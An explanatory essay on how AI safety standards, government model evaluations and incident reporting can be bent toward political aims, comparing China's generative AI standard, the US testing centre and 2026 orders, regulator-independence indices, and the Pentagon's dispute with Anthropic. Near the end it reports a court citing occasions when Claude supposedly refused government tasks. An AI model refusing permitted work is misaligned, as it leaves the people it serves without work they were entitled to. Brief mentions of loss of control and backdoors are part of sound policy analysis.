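# Independence of AI safety standards, evaluations and incident reporting from governments' political-security aims

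## Safety, national security and political security

Since 2023 a number of governments have set up public bodies to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Between them, these bodies write technical standards, test models before or after release, and collect reports of things that have gone wrong. Nearly all of this work is called "AI safety", a label that covers tests with very little in common. American and British government testers check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or misuse biology, for example by explaining how to grow a pathogen. China's national standard for generative AI services (chatbots, image generators and similar products open to the public) has an appendix of "main safety risks". The first entry is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security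 and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A chatbot can fail the Chinese test by criticising the Communist Party's monopoly on power, which CSET gave as an example of the targeted content when it introduced an earlier draft of the standard.

The same country can run both weapons tests and political tests, though. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that both are run by some institutions in the network that represents China in international talks on AI safety. These institutions test for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image, and they test whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear, according to the paper. In any country, a government that runs safety tests also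 wants to stay in office, carry out its programme, keep its secrets and see its companies do well.

### What the terms cover

Technical safety means preventing harm caused by accidents with AI, misuse of it or loss of control over it. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits people set for it and nobody can stop it. One can describe a technical safety failure without mentioning anyone's political opinions. For example, a hospital chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug is unsafe under any government.

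National security, in its ordinary English sense, is the protection of a country and its people against grave threats, mostly from hostile states and armed groups. For example, a ministry might adopt a foreign model that contains a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an outsider take control of the system or extract data from it. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially abbreviated CAISSI since autumn 2026), looks for backdoors in rival countries' models as one of its jobs. Its mission statement is in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Technical safety and national security overlap a good deal. A model that walks a user through making a nerve agent is a problem for both, and the same test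 detects it.

Political security is the protection of a state's ruling system and leadership, and it is an official category in Chinese doctrine. The Chinese government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) identifies the security of state power and of the political system as the core of political security. For China, that means keeping the Communist Party in power and maintaining the socialist system. A chatbot that argues persuasively for multi-party elections injures nobody, but it threatens political security in this sense.

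Chinese law also places political security inside national security. Article 2 of the 2015 statute, in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), begins its list of things to keep out of danger with the "national regime", ahead of sovereignty, territory and public welfare. Article 3 makes political security the foundation of national security work. (DigiChina is a translation project at Stanford University. The Hong Kong government has "state power" in its English text where DigiChina has "national regime", which sounds milder but renders the same article.)

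Most Western governments do not use the category "political security", but any government can aim to keep the ruling system or its leaders in power. The plain name for this aim is regime protection. A rough check is to ask whom a test protects. A test that catches criticism of the governing party protects the government from voters, whereas one that catches fake polling-place instructions protects the procedure by which voters can dismiss a government.

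Incumbent priorities are narrower, covering only the policy agenda of whoever currently holds office. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and CAISI's new name follows that usage. For now, the order defines the new phrase as the technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An agency that kept writing "AI" would not endanger the American political system. The order reflects one president's preference, and a successor can withdraw it.

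### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In a note to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, another draft standard, CSET's translators define "safety" as protection from accidental harm and "security" as protection from deliberate harm, and say they chose between the two words at their own discretion. The Chinese drafters' English title for the standard used "security", but CSET changed it to "safety" because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

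That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't address the political part of the problem. A chatbot can produce subversive text without malfunctioning in an engineer's sense or being attacked. CSET described the draft as mainly a means of stopping content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and copyright infringement to criticism of Party rule. The more important ambiguity in anquan is therefore who or what is to be protected. If a Chinese official says only that a model should be anquan, the word doesn't specify this. The white paper uses the same two characters in its phrases for food and drug safety, economic security and political security. The translation can even change within a sentence. The English text of *China's National Security in the New Era* describes national security as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", where the Chinese uses anquan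 both times.

The white paper lists twenty domains of national security, including AI, politics, food, the deep sea and data. Some Chinese writers use the phrase "AI anquan" even more broadly. The think-tank report in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* covers the risks of immature technology and malicious use, but also the promotion of AI as a tool for public safety, so a new system for the police could count as progress in AI security.

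The Party's use of the term AI anquan may be shifting. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told China Media Project in 2024 that the Party had mostly used it to mean ideological security, political stability and control of content, but over the past year had begun to use it more as Westerners do. Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, wrote in 2025 that the belief in convergence "deserves caution" because the leading Chinese developers had signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, yet the generative AI standard that followed still put political violations at the top of its list. Sheehan and Colville can both be right, since the institutes that Singer and colleagues describe use the same word for tests about weapons and tests about the nation's image. Readers have to look at the test questions to tell which kind of test is meant.

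### Standards, evaluations and incident reports

A standard specifies what a system or its developer must do and how a tester checks compliance. Committees write standards, usually with industry representatives. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 proposed and administers the generative AI standard, which two state agencies issued in April 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In the United States, NIST staff help companies develop voluntary standards.

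An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate their own models, and governments increasingly evaluate them too. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British government's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

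An incident report describes something that went wrong or nearly did, including which system was involved, what it did and who was harmed. Developers, businesses that use a model, members of the public and journalists all write such reports. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, receives reports of serious incidents from the developers of the most capable models. American practice is less settled. According to TechRadar, a White House task force that President Trump created in autumn 2026 has several jobs, including reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

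Car safety shows how standards, tests and incident reports work together. The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares the results with the public and prescribes national standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this process with the looser arrangements for AI. Crashes on the road also reveal dangers that the tests missed. In AI, likewise, a standard sets out what testers should look for, the results help a company or regulator decide about release, and an incident after release exposes a gap that a new test can cover.

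Chinese rules connect these steps. Before launching a public generative AI service, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The generative AI standard exists partly to support that filing. For the safety assessment, the standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk in its appendix and is updated at least once a month.

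A political aim introduced at one point in such a system will affect the rest of it. If a committee lists criticism of the government as a risk, testers write questions about it, a model that answers candidly loses marks, and a candid answer to a member of the public can count as an incident. This can happen even when the testers have no political motive and accurately measure what the committee told them to measure.

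### Four motives

Critics who accuse a government of politicising AI safety may suspect any of several motives, and the remedy depends on the motive. The most serious is protecting the regime, because a ruling party that fears for its survival will be reluctant to leave AI safety to an independent committee.

By comparison, an incumbent's agenda is ordinary politics. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They may well be right about the shift, but their own wish for the renamed institute to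 treat public safety as equal to innovation and national security is also a policy preference. Voters can choose between these priorities, and a change of emphasis after an election does not show that a government has falsified a test.

Secrecy for defence reasons has a technical justification that the other motives lack. NIST explained in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A full transcript of such a model's answers about chemical weapons would give readers instructions for making them. Competent safety work therefore includes withholding some material, and outsiders who treat everything unpublished as a cover-up will often be wrong.

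A government testing body's mission can openly favour domestic industry. NIST lists testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers as part of CAISI's mission, along with guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The two commercial aims do not require CAISI to bias its results, but they give it a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones, and it evaluates both.

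In a hypothetical case, a national standards committee adds questions about the country's founding leader to a chatbot safety test, and any model that mentions the famine he caused loses marks. Adding these questions is regime protection, even if every other question on the test is about explosives.

In another country, a newly elected government tells its testing institute to stop measuring bias in hiring software, which the previous government had ordered it to do. This decision reflects the incumbent's agenda and has nothing to do with the survival of the political system. It may be foolish, and the next election may reverse it.

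A third government's institute discovers that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. It withholds the prompts and answers for reasons of defence secrecy, but it announces which model failed, so the public still learns the most important finding.

An institute might find the same serious flaw in two models, one foreign and one domestic. It might then publish its report on the foreign model but classify the other report, on the grounds that the armed forces use the domestic model and an enemy could exploit the flaw. That reason may be true, but the decision also spares a national company embarrassment and gives it an advantage over its rival. Outsiders cannot tell from the classification whether the motive was defence secrecy or favour to industry, and the officials involved may not know which weighed more with them.

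Insulating the work means ensuring that testers would look for the same dangers and report the same results regardless of the effect on the government's standing, its programme or its favourite firms. Whether a state can do that is a separate question from whether an outsider could tell, since outsiders see only what the state releases. An institute could be entirely honest about those two models and be unable to prove it. Openness also does not guarantee independence. The appendix to the Chinese standard is public, and it puts political content first.

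## What independence consists of and how it is measured

A government that wants a particular result from its AI testers can apply pressure at five points. It can influence which dangers they look for (scope), how they test for them (method), what they conclude (findings), who gets to read the report (publication), and who does the work and with what budget (staff and money). A testing body can be independent at some of these points but not others. For example, it may choose its own methods while a minister decides case by case what the public sees.

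### The five control points

Interference with scope means adding a danger to the list, or removing one, for political reasons. Anyone can see an addition if the list is public, as with the entry on subversion in China's generative AI standard. Removals are harder to notice because a test that isn't run produces no result. An outsider can still find one by comparing this year's list with last year's if the testing body publishes both.

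Officials can also influence an evaluation through its method, which is less noticeable than changing the report. Suppose two teams test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. One gives the model an hour and a plain prompt, and the other gives it a week and a set of hacking tools. They may reach opposite conclusions without either team lying. An official who wants a reassuring answer can therefore ask for an easier test or a lower pass mark. A change to the test plan with no stated technical reason can be a sign of this interference, especially if it came after the first results. If the testers never published a plan, outsiders have nothing to compare the test with.

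The crudest kind of interference is altering findings, such as by deleting a failed test or changing "fails" to "largely meets". The evidence stays inside the organisation, in earlier drafts, emails and the memories of the people who wrote them, and usually becomes public only through a leak, a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry. Another laboratory may also repeat the test and get a different number.

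A government that controls publication can withhold a report, delay it until after a product launch, or release only favorable reports. Outsiders can compare the number of tests a body has completed with the number of reports it has released. A gap alone is weak evidence of political interference, since some reports contain material that nobody should publish. It is stronger evidence if the missing reports are all about domestic companies.

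Control over staff and money gives a government gradual influence over the rest of a body's work. A minister who can't change a report can decline to reappoint the director who signed it. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) describes cases of this kind among European regulators. Portugal's government did not reappoint the chairman of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he had quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. The head of Denmark's environment agency resigned because he thought a new government wanted to deprive environmental work of funds. Departure dates and budget figures are usually public, but the reasons behind them are open to dispute. When British ministers replaced the head of the Office of Fair Trading in 2000, some observers told the *Financial Times* that he had refused politically inspired demands for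 inquiries, while others thought he wasn't capable of doing the job.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

Formal independence consists of legal protections such as a fixed term for the director, a separate budget or a right to publish. Hanretty and Koop define actual independence as the degree to which an agency makes its daily decisions without threats or inducements from politicians, and without considering their preferences. By this definition, a director who guesses what the minister wants and supplies it has lost independence, even if the minister never gave an instruction.

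Governments have granted formal independence to hundreds of regulators. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, argued that democracies need some institutions outside the control of the current majority. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, explains that politicians think only as far as the next election and one parliament can't bind the next, so everyone expects their policies to change. For example, a government that opens its telephone market may sincerely promise to treat newcomers fairly. If investors expect it to favour the old state monopoly later, they will stay away, and the policy will fail even though the government hasn't broken its promise. The government can make the promise credible by handing the decisions to an agency with different incentives.

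Managers normally delegate to people who share their goals, but Gilardi (2007) points out in *Same, But Different* that delegating to gain credibility requires the reverse. The agent must not be prone to the same changes of mind as the government, and the government must have no opportunity to influence the agent's decisions. Majone's theory is about promises, whereas a safety test produces a statement of fact. But a government that announces "our laboratory found this model safe" has much the same credibility problem as one that promises to treat investors fairly.

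### Gilardi's index

To test Majone's explanation, Gilardi wrote 21 questions to measure an agency's formal independence. They fall into five groups, covering the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, an agency scores 1 if its head's term is more than eight years, 0.6 if it is five years, and 0 if there is no fixed term. On dismissal, it scores 0.67 if the law allows the head to be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will. Gilardi averaged the answers within each group, then averaged the five group scores.

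The groups differ in size, so the questions carry different weights. Each of the six questions about the head counts for one-thirtieth of the total, while the single question about regulatory powers counts for a fifth. Gilardi conceded that any way of combining the parts is arbitrary and said he had chosen the simplest.

Gilardi scored the independence of 33 regulators in seven Western European countries. The Belgian and Italian electricity regulators scored 0.75, while Germany, where the government regulated electricity itself, scored 0. Governments had given economic regulators more independence than food and medicines regulators. They had given less independence where many political actors had to agree to any change of policy, which already makes promises harder to break. Both results fit Majone's theory. Majone had also expected international economic ties to matter, but Gilardi found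 no sign that they did. The gap between economic and safety regulators is discouraging for AI, because testing AI has more in common with regulating food safety than with regulating telephone tariffs.

The index also misses much of what an AI testing body needs. More than half of the questions are about appointments, budgets and staff. None covers who chooses the test methods, and the closest to publication is whether the government or parliament must approve the annual report. A testing institute could therefore score well and still be unable to release any results. Prévost (2019) adapted the approach for national statistical offices, which also exist to produce findings, and included the question of who defines the statistical programme. The equivalent for a testing body is who decides the scope of its testing.

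Other researchers have challenged the weights. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, gathered data on 175 agencies worldwide, treated independence as a hidden quality, and estimated from the data how strongly each legal provision indicates it. According to their later paper, the method of appointing the head did not work as a measure, so they dropped it. A rule on whether the head may hold another public office was among the best indicators, and the source of funding was among the weakest. Funding's low weight means only that funding rules don't vary in step with the other provisions. A budget cut can hurt an agency just as badly whatever weight the model gives funding.

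### How far the law determines practice

The evidence that formal independence produces actual independence is mixed. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) report Maggetti's comparison of 16 European regulators, which found a weak positive relationship between the two that was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's seemed less so. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. But 16 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

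Hanretty and Koop studied 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They could not observe political pressure directly, so they traced the careers of 321 chief executives and calculated, for each agency, how often a new chief arrived within six months of a change of government and how quickly chiefs turned over in general. High figures suggest that politicians choose chiefs to suit themselves.

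Before adjustment for other factors, there was almost no correlation between formal and actual independence (0.03). Once Hanretty and Koop controlled for the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a decision, formal independence made a statistically significant difference to actual independence. One plausible reason for the weak initial correlation is that some countries with a strong legal culture see less need for protective statutes. Germany and Austria, for example, score low on Gilardi's index, while Italy scores high.

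Even then, raising formal independence by one standard deviation raised actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an equivalent rise in the rule of law raised it far more. In Greece, for example, the new government replaced the financial markets regulator's entire board after the 2004 election. Hanretty and Koop estimate that Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample to make it as independent as Germany's BaFin. Such a statute is still worth having, because a parliament can pass one in a year but can't legislate a legal culture.

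Low turnover does not by itself show independence, because an obedient director also keeps the job. Hanretty and Koop looked into the 26 chiefs who had served for twelve years or more, all in established democracies, and found no sign of subservience. In a one-party state no rival party takes office, so an outsider learns very little from a director's long tenure.

### Two legal models

Nuclear regulators faced a conflict of interest long before AI testers did. Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) obliges each member state to set up a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". The state must also ensure "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy".

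Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires "effective" separation of the regulator from promoters and operators, including state-owned ones, but not from the government as such. It doesn't define "effective". Member states report on their own compliance and question one another at review meetings at least every three years. A body that both tests AI models and champions the national AI industry, as CAISI is meant to do under its mission statement, would be hard to reconcile with Article 8.

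In *Commission v Germany* (2010, case C-518/07), the European Court of Justice went further. It held that independence normally means that a public body can "act completely freely, without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure", including pressure from the state. The case concerned an EU directive that required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany's federal states, the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data were subject to scrutiny by the state government. The Court rejected Germany's argument that these authorities needed independence only from the companies.

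The Court held that "the mere risk" of political influence was enough, without proof that any German minister had interfered. It gave two reasons. An authority that knows its supervisors' past decisions may fall into "prior compliance", doing what they would want before they ask. The authority must also be above suspicion of partiality. The Court added that a government can be an interested party, because it may want access to the data or want to favour companies that matter to the local economy.

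The decision is open to criticism. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had found no evidence that the scrutiny hindered the authorities, and thought the Commission should have to prove that it did. *The Independence Illusion*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, agrees with him. But prior compliance involves no instruction and no altered draft, so it would leave almost no evidence, and a court that insisted on proof would rarely detect it.

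### The argument for insulation

The argument for binding a government that sponsors safety tests is that findings are useful only if people believe them, and people will believe them only if the sponsor could not have changed them.

The premise about usefulness is true of most audiences, because foreign governments, customers and the public can't act on a finding they distrust. It is less true of developers. An engineer who learns from a government tester that a model leaks passwords can reproduce the fault and fix it without trusting the tester.

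Even when a government could have changed a result, people will often believe it if it embarrasses that government, and they can believe it if other laboratories have repeated it. But when a result suits the sponsor and nobody else can repeat the test, readers have little reason to believe it unless the sponsor was unable to change it. Much government testing of unreleased models is like this, since few others have access to the models.

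So the conclusion holds for those cases, but readers must also be able to see the restraint, because a minister who privately decides not to interfere does not add credibility.

Another possible response is to keep a respected measurement agency away from politically valuable results. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, warned that asking NIST to evaluate specific AI systems would give others an incentive to influence the outcome. He pointed to reports that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. He wanted NIST to concentrate on measurement science. That might protect NIST's reputation, but whoever tests the systems instead will face the same pressure.

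### Three objections

Germany objected to independence on democratic grounds before the European Court of Justice. It argued that officials should take instructions from a government that answers to parliament, because otherwise voters have no control over them. For AI, that would include instructions on which dangers to test for. The Court replied that parliament keeps plenty of influence over an independent authority. Parliament or the government may appoint its managers, the legislature defines its powers and can require reports, and the courts review its decisions.

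Another objection is that no standard is free of values. Suppose a standard allows a model to give dangerous chemical instructions once in a thousand attempts. Whoever chose that figure had to judge how much danger is acceptable, which can't be settled by measurement alone. Insulating the experts would then only replace the voters' values with the experts' own.

The more practical objection is that a body free of its minister's control may come under the influence of the companies it tests. The commission that investigated the Fukushima nuclear disaster found that relations between the Japanese regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Gilardi's index does not measure this risk. It gives agencies the highest score on funding if their money comes from outside the government, which often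 means fees from the firms they regulate. AI testers face a further risk because their access to unreleased models often depends on voluntary agreements with the developers.

The best reply to the democratic objection and the one about values is to separate choosing aims from altering findings. Elected politicians may decide which dangers matter and how much risk to accept, but not how many dangerous answers the model gave. If it gave four in a thousand attempts, that number is the same under a strict government that would ban the model and a lax one that would approve it. The answer to the industry objection is to watch for company influence as well as government influence at each control point. Gilardi and Maggetti do this for regulators, counting contacts and job moves in both directions.

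Aims and findings are sometimes hard to separate. A minister who removes a danger from the list a week after a bad trial run has formally changed an aim but in effect suppressed a finding. Requiring aims to be public and fixed before testing begins would prevent this, but a minister who already expects domestic models to do badly on privacy could still leave it out from the start. Pass marks are also hard to classify, because setting one is a political choice that officials often present as a technical result.

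The line also offers no defence against a bad aim, since testers can count criticisms of the ruling party quite accurately.

### Scoring an invented institute

Suppose a national AI testing institute has been running for three years. An outsider gives it two scores at each control point, one for its legal protection and one for its record. The legal score is 1 if the government can't intervene without breaking the law, 0.5 if it can intervene but only in public, and 0 if it can intervene in secret. The record score is 1 if there is no sign of interference, 0.5 if the government intervened with published reasons, and 0 if an unexplained event looks like interference.

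| Control point | Law | Score | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The minister lists the dangers to test in a public letter each year | 0.5 | One letter dropped hiring bias and gave reasons | 0.5 |
| Method | Only the institute may choose tests and pass marks | 1 | The institute lowered a pass mark after a domestic model's trial run and gave no reason | 0 |
| Findings | Nobody outside the institute may alter a report | 1 | No sign of alteration | 1 |
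| Publication | The minister may withhold any report without announcing it | 0 | The accounts list twelve tests, but the website has nine reports | 0 |
| Staff and money | The director has a protected five-year term, and the ministry sets the budget in public | 0.5 | The ministry cut the budget by a fifth and gave reasons | 0.5 |

The averages are 0.6 for the law and 0.4 for the record. An average like Gilardi's is useful for comparing dozens of regulators, but it is misleading here because a government needs only one open control point to interfere. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has rewritten the nine reports on the website, but that doesn't make up for the three that are missing. The five separate scores are more informative than the average, and the zeros deserve attention first.

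The law gives the institute full control of its methods, and the institute itself moved the pass mark. It may have had a sound technical reason, or the director may have been thinking about next year's budget. If the law had required the institute to publish pass marks before each test, the change would have been harder to present as routine. Requiring the institute to announce every completed test, even when the minister withholds the report, would raise the legal score for publication from 0 to 0.5 without revealing anything dangerous.

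The score of 1 for the record on findings is the least certain in the table, because it would be the same if an official had rewritten a report and the staff had kept quiet.

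## How national security frameworks treat AI safety

The laws and orders that define a country's national security also determine much about its AI testing, such as which officials supervise the work and what stays secret. Countries differ in whether they name protection of the ruling system as an aim, where they place AI safety, which systems they exempt from safety rules, and who may withhold test results.

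### China

Xi Jinping set out the "overall national security concept" in 2014, and the 2015 National Security Law wrote it into statute. The concept brings every kind of threat, from invasion to food shortages, into one plan led by the Communist Party. Article 3 of the law makes political security the foundation of national security work and the people's security its purpose. A Chinese official who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model could therefore cite the same article as a colleague who wanted to keep the danger quiet. Article 4 puts the Party in charge of national security work, so the Party would decide between them.

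Article 25, on network security, covers both hacking and unwelcome speech. In a single sentence, it requires the state to prevent and punish cyberattacks, intrusions, the theft of secrets, and the spread of unlawful and harmful information.

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no tests or thresholds. Another new article places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and the overall national security concept, a doctrine founded on political security. The amendment therefore gives AI safety supervision a firmer legal basis and also ties it to that doctrine.

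The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is the more technical document. China's internet emergency response centre drafted it with companies and research institutes under the CAC's guidance and released it in September 2025. It covers loss of human control over AI and the use of models to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American or British tester would recognise both dangers, which supports Matt Sheehan's view of how the Party's use of anquan is shifting. But the framework isn't binding, whereas a company that wants to file a chatbot has to take the generative AI standard into account.

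China's exemptions depend largely on who will use the system. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company or laboratory develops without offering them to that public. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission. An unreleased model may be more dangerous than a released one, so a regulator worried mainly about accidents and weapons would have reason to cover it. Exempting such models makes more sense if the regulator's main concern is what the public reads, but it would also fit ordinary consumer protection, since many countries' product rules apply only once something goes on sale.

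Chinese agencies have ample legal grounds for withholding test results. The state secrets law covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. A 2024 revision also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that isn't a state secret but would have adverse effects if it leaked. This could include a test report that embarrassed a ministry.

### The American order and memorandum of June 2026

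Neither of President Trump's two main documents on AI and national security mentions keeping anyone in office, and neither contains the word "safety".

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 1 declares that the United States leads the world in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and that advanced models raise new national security considerations. To defend against hackers, Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to step up the protection of military and civilian networks, and tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and patch software flaws. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which criminals use AI to break into computers.

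Under section 3, officials must develop a classified benchmark, or set of secret tests, to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes that designation after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

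Those 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no waiting period before the public release. Earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, which describes the shorter period as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a developer may decline the whole procedure. But according to the analysis on Mondaq, a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

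The scope of this testing is public and covers only cyber capability. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen, or that escaped its operators' control, would not qualify for designation on those grounds. The testing method is secret. The NSA director decides on the designation, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't require anyone to publish even the number of models assessed. NIST has only a consulting role.

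There is a sound technical reason to keep a benchmark secret, since publishing it would let developers train their models on the questions and show attackers which skills the government fears most. That reason doesn't justify secrecy about how trusted partners are chosen. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and the order provides no criteria for who gets it, as the analysis on Mondaq points out. An administration could favour friendly companies when choosing partners and leave little evidence of it. The order would not prevent this, though nothing in it suggests that this was the intention.

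Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and an engineer would accept most of its definitions. For example, it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum therefore includes technical safety under other names, but defines it from the point of view of a commander who needs the system to obey. A targeting system that reliably followed a reckless order could meet all four definitions, though separate clauses require lawful use and hold commanders responsible for it.

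The memorandum also forbids agencies to develop or use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias", or carry out unlawful surveillance. As written, this is the opposite of the Chinese approach. But the memorandum doesn't define ideological bias, and it requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, summarises the contract rule as one against conduct inconsistent with administration policy. Officials under any administration could invoke the clause on ideological bias to enforce that administration's priorities, for example by objecting that a chatbot's answers on immigration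 were too liberal or too conservative.

Publication of test methods also goes through the White House. The Secretary of War (as the administration calls the defence secretary), acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication. They can catch details that would help an enemy, but the memorandum doesn't limit their grounds for objecting, so they could also object to a method because a favoured model does badly on it. A classified annex covers further matters, which outsiders can't assess.

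In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, accused the Trump administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The timing gives the complaint some support, because Trump rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and its guidance immediately but gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems.

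### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June memorandum requires that no company be able to block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend. By then the Pentagon was in court over that issue with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms limiting how the government could use Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

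In March 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This lets the government stop its contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged both declarations. In August a federal court in California struck one down because it was invalid under the statute and because the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

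The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the Californian conclusions. Their case depended largely on whether the statute required malice on Anthropic's part, and they held that it did not. They accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but ruled that the label rested "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected its free speech claim.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. In the German data protection case, the European Court of Justice had also accepted a mere risk of influence as enough, but it did so to protect a supervisory authority from the government,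 not to let the government protect itself from a supplier.

The Pentagon's argument is serious. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might restrict halfway through, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. Anthropic replied in court that immediate designation was not the only reasonable option. The Pentagon could, for instance, have bought another company's model, which would have given it control of its own tools without restricting what contractors could use. The California finding of retaliation also makes it hard to treat the dispute as purely about military reliability.

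Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

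These events are only indirectly relevant to safety testing, since none involved an official altering a test. Government testers depend on developers to hand over unreleased models and explain their weaknesses. A company that has seen a rival lose defence business after a public argument about safe use may become more guarded. The Washington judges also relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which gives other developers a reason to describe theirs less frankly.

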